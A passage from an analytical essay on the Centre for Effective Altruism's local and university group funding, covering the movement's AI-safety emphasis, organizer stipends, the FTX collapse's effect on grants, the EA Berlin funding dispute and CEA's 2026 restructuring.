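Robinson called CEA's policy "principles-first", meaning that it promoted a way of thinking about how to do good above any particular cause. He also said CEA would sometimes have to choose between causes, and he expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention. He said the opinions of CEA's staff, its funders, and people who had thought a lot about the question influenced those choices. Most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team that worked on global catastrophic risks, and Robinson said he would probably feel it was wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about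 animal welfare. CEA also needed to show progress on measures its funders cared about.

These influences affect one another. A commenter pointed out that what CEA can get funded affects who wants to work there, and that the staff then choose which experts to trust. Robinson himself worried about an echo chamber in which leaders' surveys could justify a focus on existential risk, which would lead CEA to invite more people who work on it to the next leaders' meeting, and so to the next survey. But he rejected the idea of following the priorities of the wider community, whose members he saw as CEA's team and not its customers. Another critic complained that CEA's website didn't link to the forum post that explained these influences, so newcomers to the site had no way to learn about them.

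The CBG programme is less tied to AI than this might suggest, since AI Safety India is the only group on its 2026 list devoted to a single cause. But the group's inclusion shows that CEA will use the programme to fund that kind of organizing.

Robinson defended the movement's breadth again after a wave of hostile press coverage in autumn 2026. In an AFP interview that eNCA published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he agreed that AI safety gets the most emphasis but said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", because global health and development has received much more money for years. But money for global health mostly pays for things like bednets, so it is weak evidence of what organizers present to newcomers. A commenter on Dave's post had made the same distinction in 2023, narrowing his complaint to the money for building the movement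 itself after others corrected his belief that Open Philanthropy spent very little outside long-term causes.

### Persuasion or selection

People who choose AI may still have chosen well. If the arguments are good, we should expect many people who hear them to agree. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining, and Robinson concluded that thousands had probably done so. He was one of them. He had once thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged technology workers, but changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor.

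His story is good evidence of persuasion, but it also shows how much the persuader matters, since a friend had already spent years making the case for AI safety without success. The survey figure doesn't show which causes people moved to, or whether an argument or a retreat prompted the change.

Selection could produce the same result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 students finish the course, and 30 of them lean toward AI. Organizers offer those 30 retreats and introductions, and 60% stay. The other 70 get less attention, and only 20% stay. The group now has 18 members who favour AI and 14 who don't, so a minority view has become the majority one. Dave saw something like this at Columbia, where students who liked the early weeks but not the later ones could conclude that the movement had no place for them. He also suspected that he was overestimating the influence of course leaders,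 because the people who became deeply involved had often held similar views already.

Funders have a reason to select this way even if they value every cause equally. Several commenters on Dave's post argued that recruiting people is worth more to AI safety, which needs people who can work out what to do, than to global health, which can turn money directly into bednets. One replied that students who cared about global poverty could take high-paying jobs and donate, so recruiting them might be worthwhile too. Even if the funders are right, a newcomer who sees AI emphasized everywhere may take this as a judgment that it is the most important problem, when it partly reflects a shortage of staff in AI safety.

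The two explanations make different predictions. If arguments are the main reason, individual students should change their minds during the course and still hold the new view a year later. If selection is the main reason, most students will finish with roughly the priorities they started with, but those who favour other causes will be more likely to leave. Social pressure should make students' priorities shift sharply after a retreat and drift back once they are home, as Dave's did. A group could check by asking all students, including those who leave, for their priorities at the start and end of the course and a year later.

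Without such records, the most likely explanation seems to be a combination of persuasion and selection by funders. Persuasion clearly happens, because people like Robinson arrive hostile and change their minds. But selection by funders is unusually well documented, because CEA's chief executive described it himself. It would also continue even if every organizer argued fairly.

### A funnel with a known end

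Besceli thinks the problem lies in the funnel itself. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, he argues that the question effective altruists often use to describe their movement, "How can I do the most good?", isn't really open if organizers already know which answers they want people to reach. He traces the emphasis on growth to startups, noting that both CEA and 80,000 Hours went through Y Combinator, a programme for new companies. Good done is harder to count than a startup's customers, and a group that pursues a substitute measure, such as career changes, may lose sight of the good it was meant to track.

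He adds that growth strengthens selection for people who already agree, because they are easier to engage. He says it also neglects members who have already taken high-impact jobs, since they have little further reason to attend. None of the long-standing effective altruists he knows belongs to a local group. If the real aim is to get people into AI safety, he thinks it would be more honest to recruit for that directly.

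McCurdy, now in charge of growth at CEA, replied that a question nobody acts on doesn't help anyone. CEA uses metrics partly to check that people are acting, although she accepted that every metric can distort behaviour. She asked critics to send evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community. She is right that a movement that only discussed how to do good would be a failure. But her request puts most of the burden on critics, when CEA is much better placed to survey the people who leave.

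There is some evidence against Besceli's claim that effective altruism is dying as a community. A commenter cited the movement's 2024 survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable, though longer-standing members were less satisfied. The survey came too early to show the effects of CEA's growth strategy.

Another commenter, Tristan Katz, compared organizers to science teachers. A teacher can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, encourage students to question it, and still hope that some become climate scientists. Katz argued that an organizer can likewise present the movement's answers and steer people toward AI safety careers. Someone asked whether the movement should be as confident in its answers as a teacher is about how a cell works. Katz conceded that it shouldn't, and suggested economics or conservation biology as a closer match. A critic replied that the arguments for AI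 catastrophe fall well short of the standard of economics, and that economists vigorously dispute them. Katz answered that some of the risks, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, are widely accepted as real, and that organizers should match their confidence to each claim.

Katz is right that having answers doesn't make a group closed-minded. How the group treats someone who studies those answers carefully and rejects them matters more. A good science teacher gives full marks to a student who understands climate change and becomes a nurse, but an organizer whose funder counts AI safety careers doesn't have that freedom. An organizer from EA Lund, in Sweden, said that his group pursued a broad range of goals regardless of what would please CEA, and that most organizers were too principled to push only career changes. But he agreed that the movement sometimes fell short on truth-seeking. As an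 example, he gave a common argument for preventing extinction, which counts the loss of all the people who would otherwise have lived. The argument assumes a disputed view in population ethics, and he thought organizers rarely told newcomers how much it depends on that view.

Recruiting for AI safety under its own name would avoid some of this. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, proposed a separate AI safety movement in his reply to Dave because he feared that AI safety would end up "eating EA". Some commenters objected that people who reach AI safety through effective altruist principles belong in the movement, and that a split would leave each side with fewer people to disagree with. Their objection doesn't seem decisive, because someone can belong to both groups. Robinson's history is another objection, since direct appeals about AI failed to persuade him for years. But his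 case shows only that some people need the longer route through effective altruism, which would still exist.

Some students already recruit their peers directly into AI safety. The Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia invited students to an interest meeting with dinner in August 2026, followed by introductory courses on AI safety and AI policy. It promises members pathways to mentors and careers in the field. This is also a recruitment funnel, and it could still put off careful thinkers or push people into unsuitable jobs, but students know when they sign up that it is meant to lead them into AI safety work.

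## Heavy spending, the FTX collapse and what CEA changed

*EA and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) describes CEA's early office to show how much had changed. In 2013 CEA worked in a poorly lit basement room at an Oxford estate agent's, salaries started at £15,000, and lunch was always cheap baguettes with hummus. By 2022, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy, had set aside billions. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give away nearly all of it. His FTX Future Fund aimed to grant between $100 million and $1 billion that year.

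### Pay and perks in 2021 and 2022

The best-documented pay for student organizers is that of the University Group Organizer Fellowship, for which Open Philanthropy published these starting ranges:

| What Open Philanthropy paid for | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Undergraduate organizer, United States | $45,000–$80,000 |
| Other organizer, United States | $60,000–$95,000 |
| Undergraduate organizer, United Kingdom | £31,800–£47,800 |
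| Other organizer, United Kingdom | £35,800–£55,900 |
| A group's expenses | commonly $2,000–$40,000 |

The salaries were full-time rates, and full-time fellows in the United States also got $14,050 for health insurance. Most fellows worked 15 hours a week or less. An American undergraduate working 15 hours of a 40-hour week would have received about $17,000 to $30,000 a year, or roughly $22 to $38 an hour. Open Philanthropy also offered a few people early in their careers more than $100,000 a year for two years through its Century Fellowship, which it designed partly for the strongest applicants to CEA's campus scheme.

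The cost of the perks is harder to establish. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, described weekly restaurant dinners, all-expenses-paid retreats and transatlantic flights to conferences. He remembered earlier meetings where people had bonded over their discomfort at spending money in fancy restaurants. He gave no amounts and mostly didn't say which funder had paid, so it is unclear from his account how much CEA spent on these perks, let alone how much came from the CBG programme.

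### Looking greedy and attracting the greedy

Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, but he found himself defending it more often than the movement's ideas. People, including some committed group members, asked him whether sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend was really the most effective use of money. He worried that the people most bothered by waste would stay away, even though they are the people a movement about using money well should want.

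He also worried that the money was affecting the judgement of people who stayed. A first-year student who starts a group focused on the long-term future can get a stipend, free travel and interesting friends, and so may not look hard for flaws in the case for longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organizers who weren't convinced by longtermism but pursued it anyway for the money. He had also heard people discuss, possibly as a joke, whether to pretend to be effective altruists for a free trip.

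Another forum user wrote that year that "the vultures are coming", meaning people who would say whatever funders wanted to hear. The user had heard of online groups that swapped tips on getting grants, and of 16-year-olds receiving more than the median American salary. One example was the Atlas Fellowship's $50,000 scholarship for talented teenagers, which was unrelated to running a group. When a commenter asked for evidence, the user conceded that the claims were based on hearsay and anecdote, and that the problem was not yet common.

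These are separate objections. Lavish spending can put outsiders off even if every organizer is sincere, and a pretender can get a grant without any outsider hearing about it. Booking cheaper hotels would improve appearances but wouldn't help a funder spot a convincing pretender. The user who warned about vultures opposed the obvious defences, including stricter grantmaking and tests of loyalty to the movement, because they would also shut out unusual people with good ideas.

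Acceptance rates varied widely by funder. The EA Infrastructure Fund accepted just under 85% of applications from university groups and Open Philanthropy about 68%, while the FTX Future Fund accepted under 5% in its open call. A high acceptance rate may only mean that good people applied, but it leaves more of the checking to whoever supervises the grant afterwards. CEA had little capacity for this supervision. When its accelerator for new university groups was still new, a CEA staff member, writing in a personal capacity, told an unhappy former organizer that the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff covered about 100 groups. The staff member said CEA couldn't keep up with every group and hoped the accelerator would add oversight.

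### The case for spending

MacAskill took the worry about appearances seriously, calling a bad reputation one of the leading threats to the movement's existence. He said that living on rice and beans is good evidence of sincerity because it is harder for people who are faking. But he thought that people noticed wasted money more readily than wasted opportunities, and that with billions available, a group that saved money by achieving less might do more harm than one that bought too many dinners. He wanted the movement to spend more while avoiding luxury and flippant talk about money.

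Commenters on Rosenfeld's post said that frugality puts people off too. One had doubted the movement's sincerity because it hesitated to pay for retreats and student groups that seemed well worth the cost. Another, who recruited staff, said more candidates asked why such important work didn't pay above the market rate than asked why it paid so much. A third gave the example of a group that refuses to pay for a bigger table at a student fair, even though it would bring in more sign-ups.

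MacAskill also argued that outreach had paid for itself. He estimated that the movement had raised over $30 billion for about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1. This was by far the weakest part of his case, because it counted fortunes that donors hadn't yet given away. If the $30 billion included all of Bankman-Fried's $24 billion, removing it leaves a return of about 30 to 1. That would still be excellent, but most of the remaining money came from a few very rich people, so it is little evidence of what a paid local organizer achieves.

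### Are paid students worth more than volunteers?

Some time after August 2022, a critic told the EAIF on the forum that it greatly overrated paid student organizers. The critic wrote that many college groups thrive on volunteers and need to pay someone only once they have about 100 members, when they can raise the money themselves. The critic also argued that paid recruiters make the movement look like it attracts "self-serving grifters", and that this harm outweighs the benefit of the extra recruits.

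Someone from the EAIF replied that groups with paid organizers seemed larger and more productive, though funders may have picked better groups to begin with. They thought the reputational harm was real but fairly small, and that people who do difficult and valuable work should be paid. Another commenter said the charge of hypocrisy assumed what it set out to prove, since paying organizers is wasteful only if they aren't worth the money. That's true, but a student who hears about the stipend at a freshers' fair hasn't seen any estimate of whether organizers are worth it, and may walk away anyway.

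Even a mild reaction to a stipend could cancel its benefit. A volunteer group might attract 100 newcomers a year and keep 10 of them, while a paid organizer with more time might attract 130. If the stipend lowers the share who stay from 10% to 8%, the group still keeps only about 10. If the share falls only to 9.5%, the group keeps about 12. These numbers are invented, and neither side of the exchange had real ones.

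The EAIF stopped funding most university groups in August 2022, before this exchange and before FTX collapsed. Its managers gave staff shortages, not reputation, as a reason. They also thought student organizers affected the movement's culture so much that they needed a funder with more time for strategy, namely Open Philanthropy. The managers conceded that with more decisions in one place, funders' mistakes would be more likely to coincide. CEA had closed its own campus scheme earlier that year, partly because it feared that its presence discouraged others from experimenting.

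In December 2024, Rose gave appearances as a reason for ending undergraduates' stipends. Citing Rosenfeld's post, he argued that organizers already have to explain unusual ideas and shouldn't also have to defend an unusual stipend. Open Philanthropy kept paying graduate students who ran groups on subjects other than effective altruism, since pay is less unusual for them.

Habryka called the decision wasteful and objected that it put organizers in a stranger position, because they would now have to tell newcomers that the club's own principles favoured paying them, but that the funder had decided against it because newcomers might not understand. He thought this had at least a hint of deception. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that a funder who counts students' reactions among the downsides isn't compromising its principles. This seems right, especially as Rose gave the reason publicly.

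The concern about poorer students is harder to dismiss. CEA took over paying the two full-time university organizers but didn't replace the part-time stipends, though it said it would look into doing so. One student who ran a group alone said Open Philanthropy's grant had made this possible, because organizing on top of studying and a job would have been too much. Another commenter cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. Jason, who had raised this problem in the comments on Rose's announcement, suggested paying only students in financial need, at ordinary campus wages. That would also answer much of the complaint about extravagance, since few people resent students for earning that much.

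### FTX and the Berlin job

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the company couldn't repay them. It had secretly passed billions to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, a fraud for which a jury convicted him a year later. His fortune disappeared and the FTX Future Fund closed, so projects that had counted on FTX money had to compete for what the remaining funders could give.

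Most of the money lost in the FTX collapse had never reached anyone. According to Forbes figures quoted in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, the FTX Foundation had given $160 million by September 2022, less than 1% of Bankman-Fried's supposed wealth. Agarwalla (2023), in *Updates to the flow of funding in EA movement building post*, tracked about $290 million spent on building the movement, roughly 15% of it from the FTX Future Fund. Another estimate, which excludes FTX, has spending on the movement's own infrastructure rising from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then falling to $117 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy's decisions drove most of that rise and fall. Groups therefore had less money than in 2022, but not obviously less than in 2021.

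The EAIF, the main alternative to CEA for a city group, was badly short of money. calebp's *EA Funds organisational update* (August 2023) put the fund's likely donations at $67,000 a month. Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1, bringing the total to about $200,000, but the fund thought it could usefully spend $800,000. Until then its chair had also worked for Open Philanthropy, which had covered all of EA Funds' running costs over the previous year. The two organizations wanted to separate so that small projects would depend less on one funder and people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. By late December the EAIF had used only $1.3 million of the $3.5 million that Open Philanthropy had offered to match.

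EA Berlin was one group affected. In autumn 2022, before FTX collapsed, the national group EA Germany asked CEA about funding a community manager for EA Berlin. EA Germany ran a hiring round and found strong candidates, but in 2023 CEA decided not to fund the job, and EA Germany cancelled it for the time being. A former organizer who ran EA Berlin on a CEA grant from 2019 to 2021 said this left only volunteers to run the movement's seventh-largest city group, which had hundreds of engaged members.

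He wrote that CEA had withdrawn money it had already committed. He had heard that the main reason was that CEA was pulling back from city groups after reports of sexual harassment in the movement that February. He found this unfair because, as far as he knew, none of the cases had happened in Germany. He concluded that relying entirely on CEA was riskier than he had thought.

CEA replied that it had never promised the money. It said it had welcomed the hiring round but warned from the start that funding wasn't guaranteed and that another full-time post in Germany would face a high bar. After FTX collapsed, it told EA Germany that funding had become less likely. It then looked at how much German groups already received and decided that the money might do more good in a new country or region. It said the harassment reports had played no part in the decision, regretted the misunderstanding,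 and agreed that groups should find more sources of money.

CEA's account is more convincing on the main point, because it describes its own conversations with EA Germany, while the former organizer was partly repeating what others had told him. But CEA still let people apply for a job it knew might not exist. FTX's collapse made the refusal more likely but doesn't fully explain it, since the bar was already high. Any new country or region must have joined the CBG programme by September 2023, because none has joined since. CEA was still short of money for organizers later in 2023, when it told donors it would be interested in funding one in Boston.

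### The 2026 restructuring

In 2025 CEA reviewed how the CBG programme fitted its strategy, and in March 2026 it announced that EA Funds will take over evaluating grants later in the year. The next head of the EAIF will probably oversee this work, but the money from Coefficient Giving will stay separate from the EAIF's. CEA will keep paying the groups already on its list and doesn't expect to change the standard for funding them.

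Most other support has ended or moved elsewhere. CEA no longer holds regular check-ins with grantees or writes new guides for them. The organizers now run their group calls and Slack workspace themselves, and people outside CEA are planning a broader event to replace the annual retreat.

CEA's reason was that the programme doesn't scale. It wants to reach many more people and prefers projects it can repeat in many places, such as its regional EAGx conferences. It tried to write a standard playbook for city and national groups but found that the best groups work in different ways and depend heavily on who leads them. It also concluded that most of the programme's impact came from the grants, so it could drop the rest and keep most of the benefit.

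CEA didn't present any of this as a response to FTX, complaints about spending or criticism of how it judges organizers, so it isn't fair to call the restructuring a victory for the programme's critics or a reform by CEA. The new structure could still change how organizers are judged if the new evaluators choose to count something other than members' careers.

CEA acknowledged that the changes have drawbacks. Some organizers who had asked for more support will now get less. CEA expects it to be harder to recruit and keep good organizers, and organizers will have fewer chances to learn from one another. They will also talk less with the people who decide on their grants, so good ideas may go unfunded. Grant decisions may also surprise organizers, which CEA acknowledged had already happened.

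These drawbacks are at odds with CEA's reasons for reducing support. If a group's success depends mainly on its leader, support that helps recruit and keep good leaders was part of what made the grants work. CEA may have checked how much the grants would achieve without it, but it published no figures. Reducing support does save staff time, and CEA may well have better uses for that time. But CEA is asking organizers in Oslo or Tel Aviv to manage with less help, and it will know them less well.

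### Trust or brand

Since FTX collapsed, CEA's wider strategy has included improving the movement's brand. Besceli argues in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that this misunderstands the problem. Effective altruism was involved in the FTX affair as well as harmed by it, because many of the movement's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried. As a small example, MacAskill's 2022 post praised him for being a vegan and driving a Corolla, as evidence of the right attitude to money. Besceli says that people who trusted that judgement had some reason to trust it less afterwards, and that better communications can't restore trust the movement hasn't earned. He would put more effort into governance, openness and accountability. He credits the charity that then housed CEA with publishing useful lessons from the affair.

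Tristan Katz disagreed with most of Besceli's essay but agreed with him on this point. Katz wished the leaders had shown more accountability, but didn't see what that had to do with building groups. A former CEA employee, who was readier to move on, wrote that there had been one bad actor and that staff had taken the scandal so seriously that some still seemed scarred by it. McCurdy, replying for CEA, addressed only growth and left the question of the brand to others.

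Besceli's point is about the people who vouched for Bankman-Fried, so the "one bad actor" reply misses it. Their distress was probably sincere, but it doesn't show what they would do differently with the next billionaire. The point also applies fairly directly to organizers, who introduce newcomers to the movement and vouch for it. An organizer could tell members who pays the group's bills and what the funder expects in return, which would need no extra money and no new strategy from CEA. Trust in the wider movement remains fragile. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) mentions the uproar when Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who had been convicted of fraud over FTX.

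### Does the movement fund itself?

In that article, Jacob Davis mainly argues that effective altruism now chiefly supports its own well-off subculture. He points to Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, which totaled roughly $840 million. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Davis thinks AI safety has little prospect of success and already attracts enormous investment. In his view, the grants therefore mainly pay for conferences, fellowships and think tanks that employ effective altruists.

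Local organizers account for so little of this that cutting all their salaries would barely change Davis's figures. If each of the eleven groups on CEA's 2026 list cost as much as EA Netherlands, about €197,000, the whole programme would cost €2.2 million, or roughly 0.3% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total, and twice as much would still be under 1%. The $5.87 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended for university organizers by April 2024 would be 0.7% of that total even if it had all gone out in one year.

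His figures also don't show that the larger grants are self-serving. Most money for cancer research goes to cancer researchers, and people don't generally object if the research is good. Investment in AI companies doesn't show that safety work has plenty of money either, since most of that investment pays for building more capable systems. But a small grant to an organizer can have a large effect on who applies for the bigger ones. If organizers mainly recruit people who already agree with the funders, the people who later receive the $490 million or advise on spending it will be less likely to notice when it is going to the wrong things.
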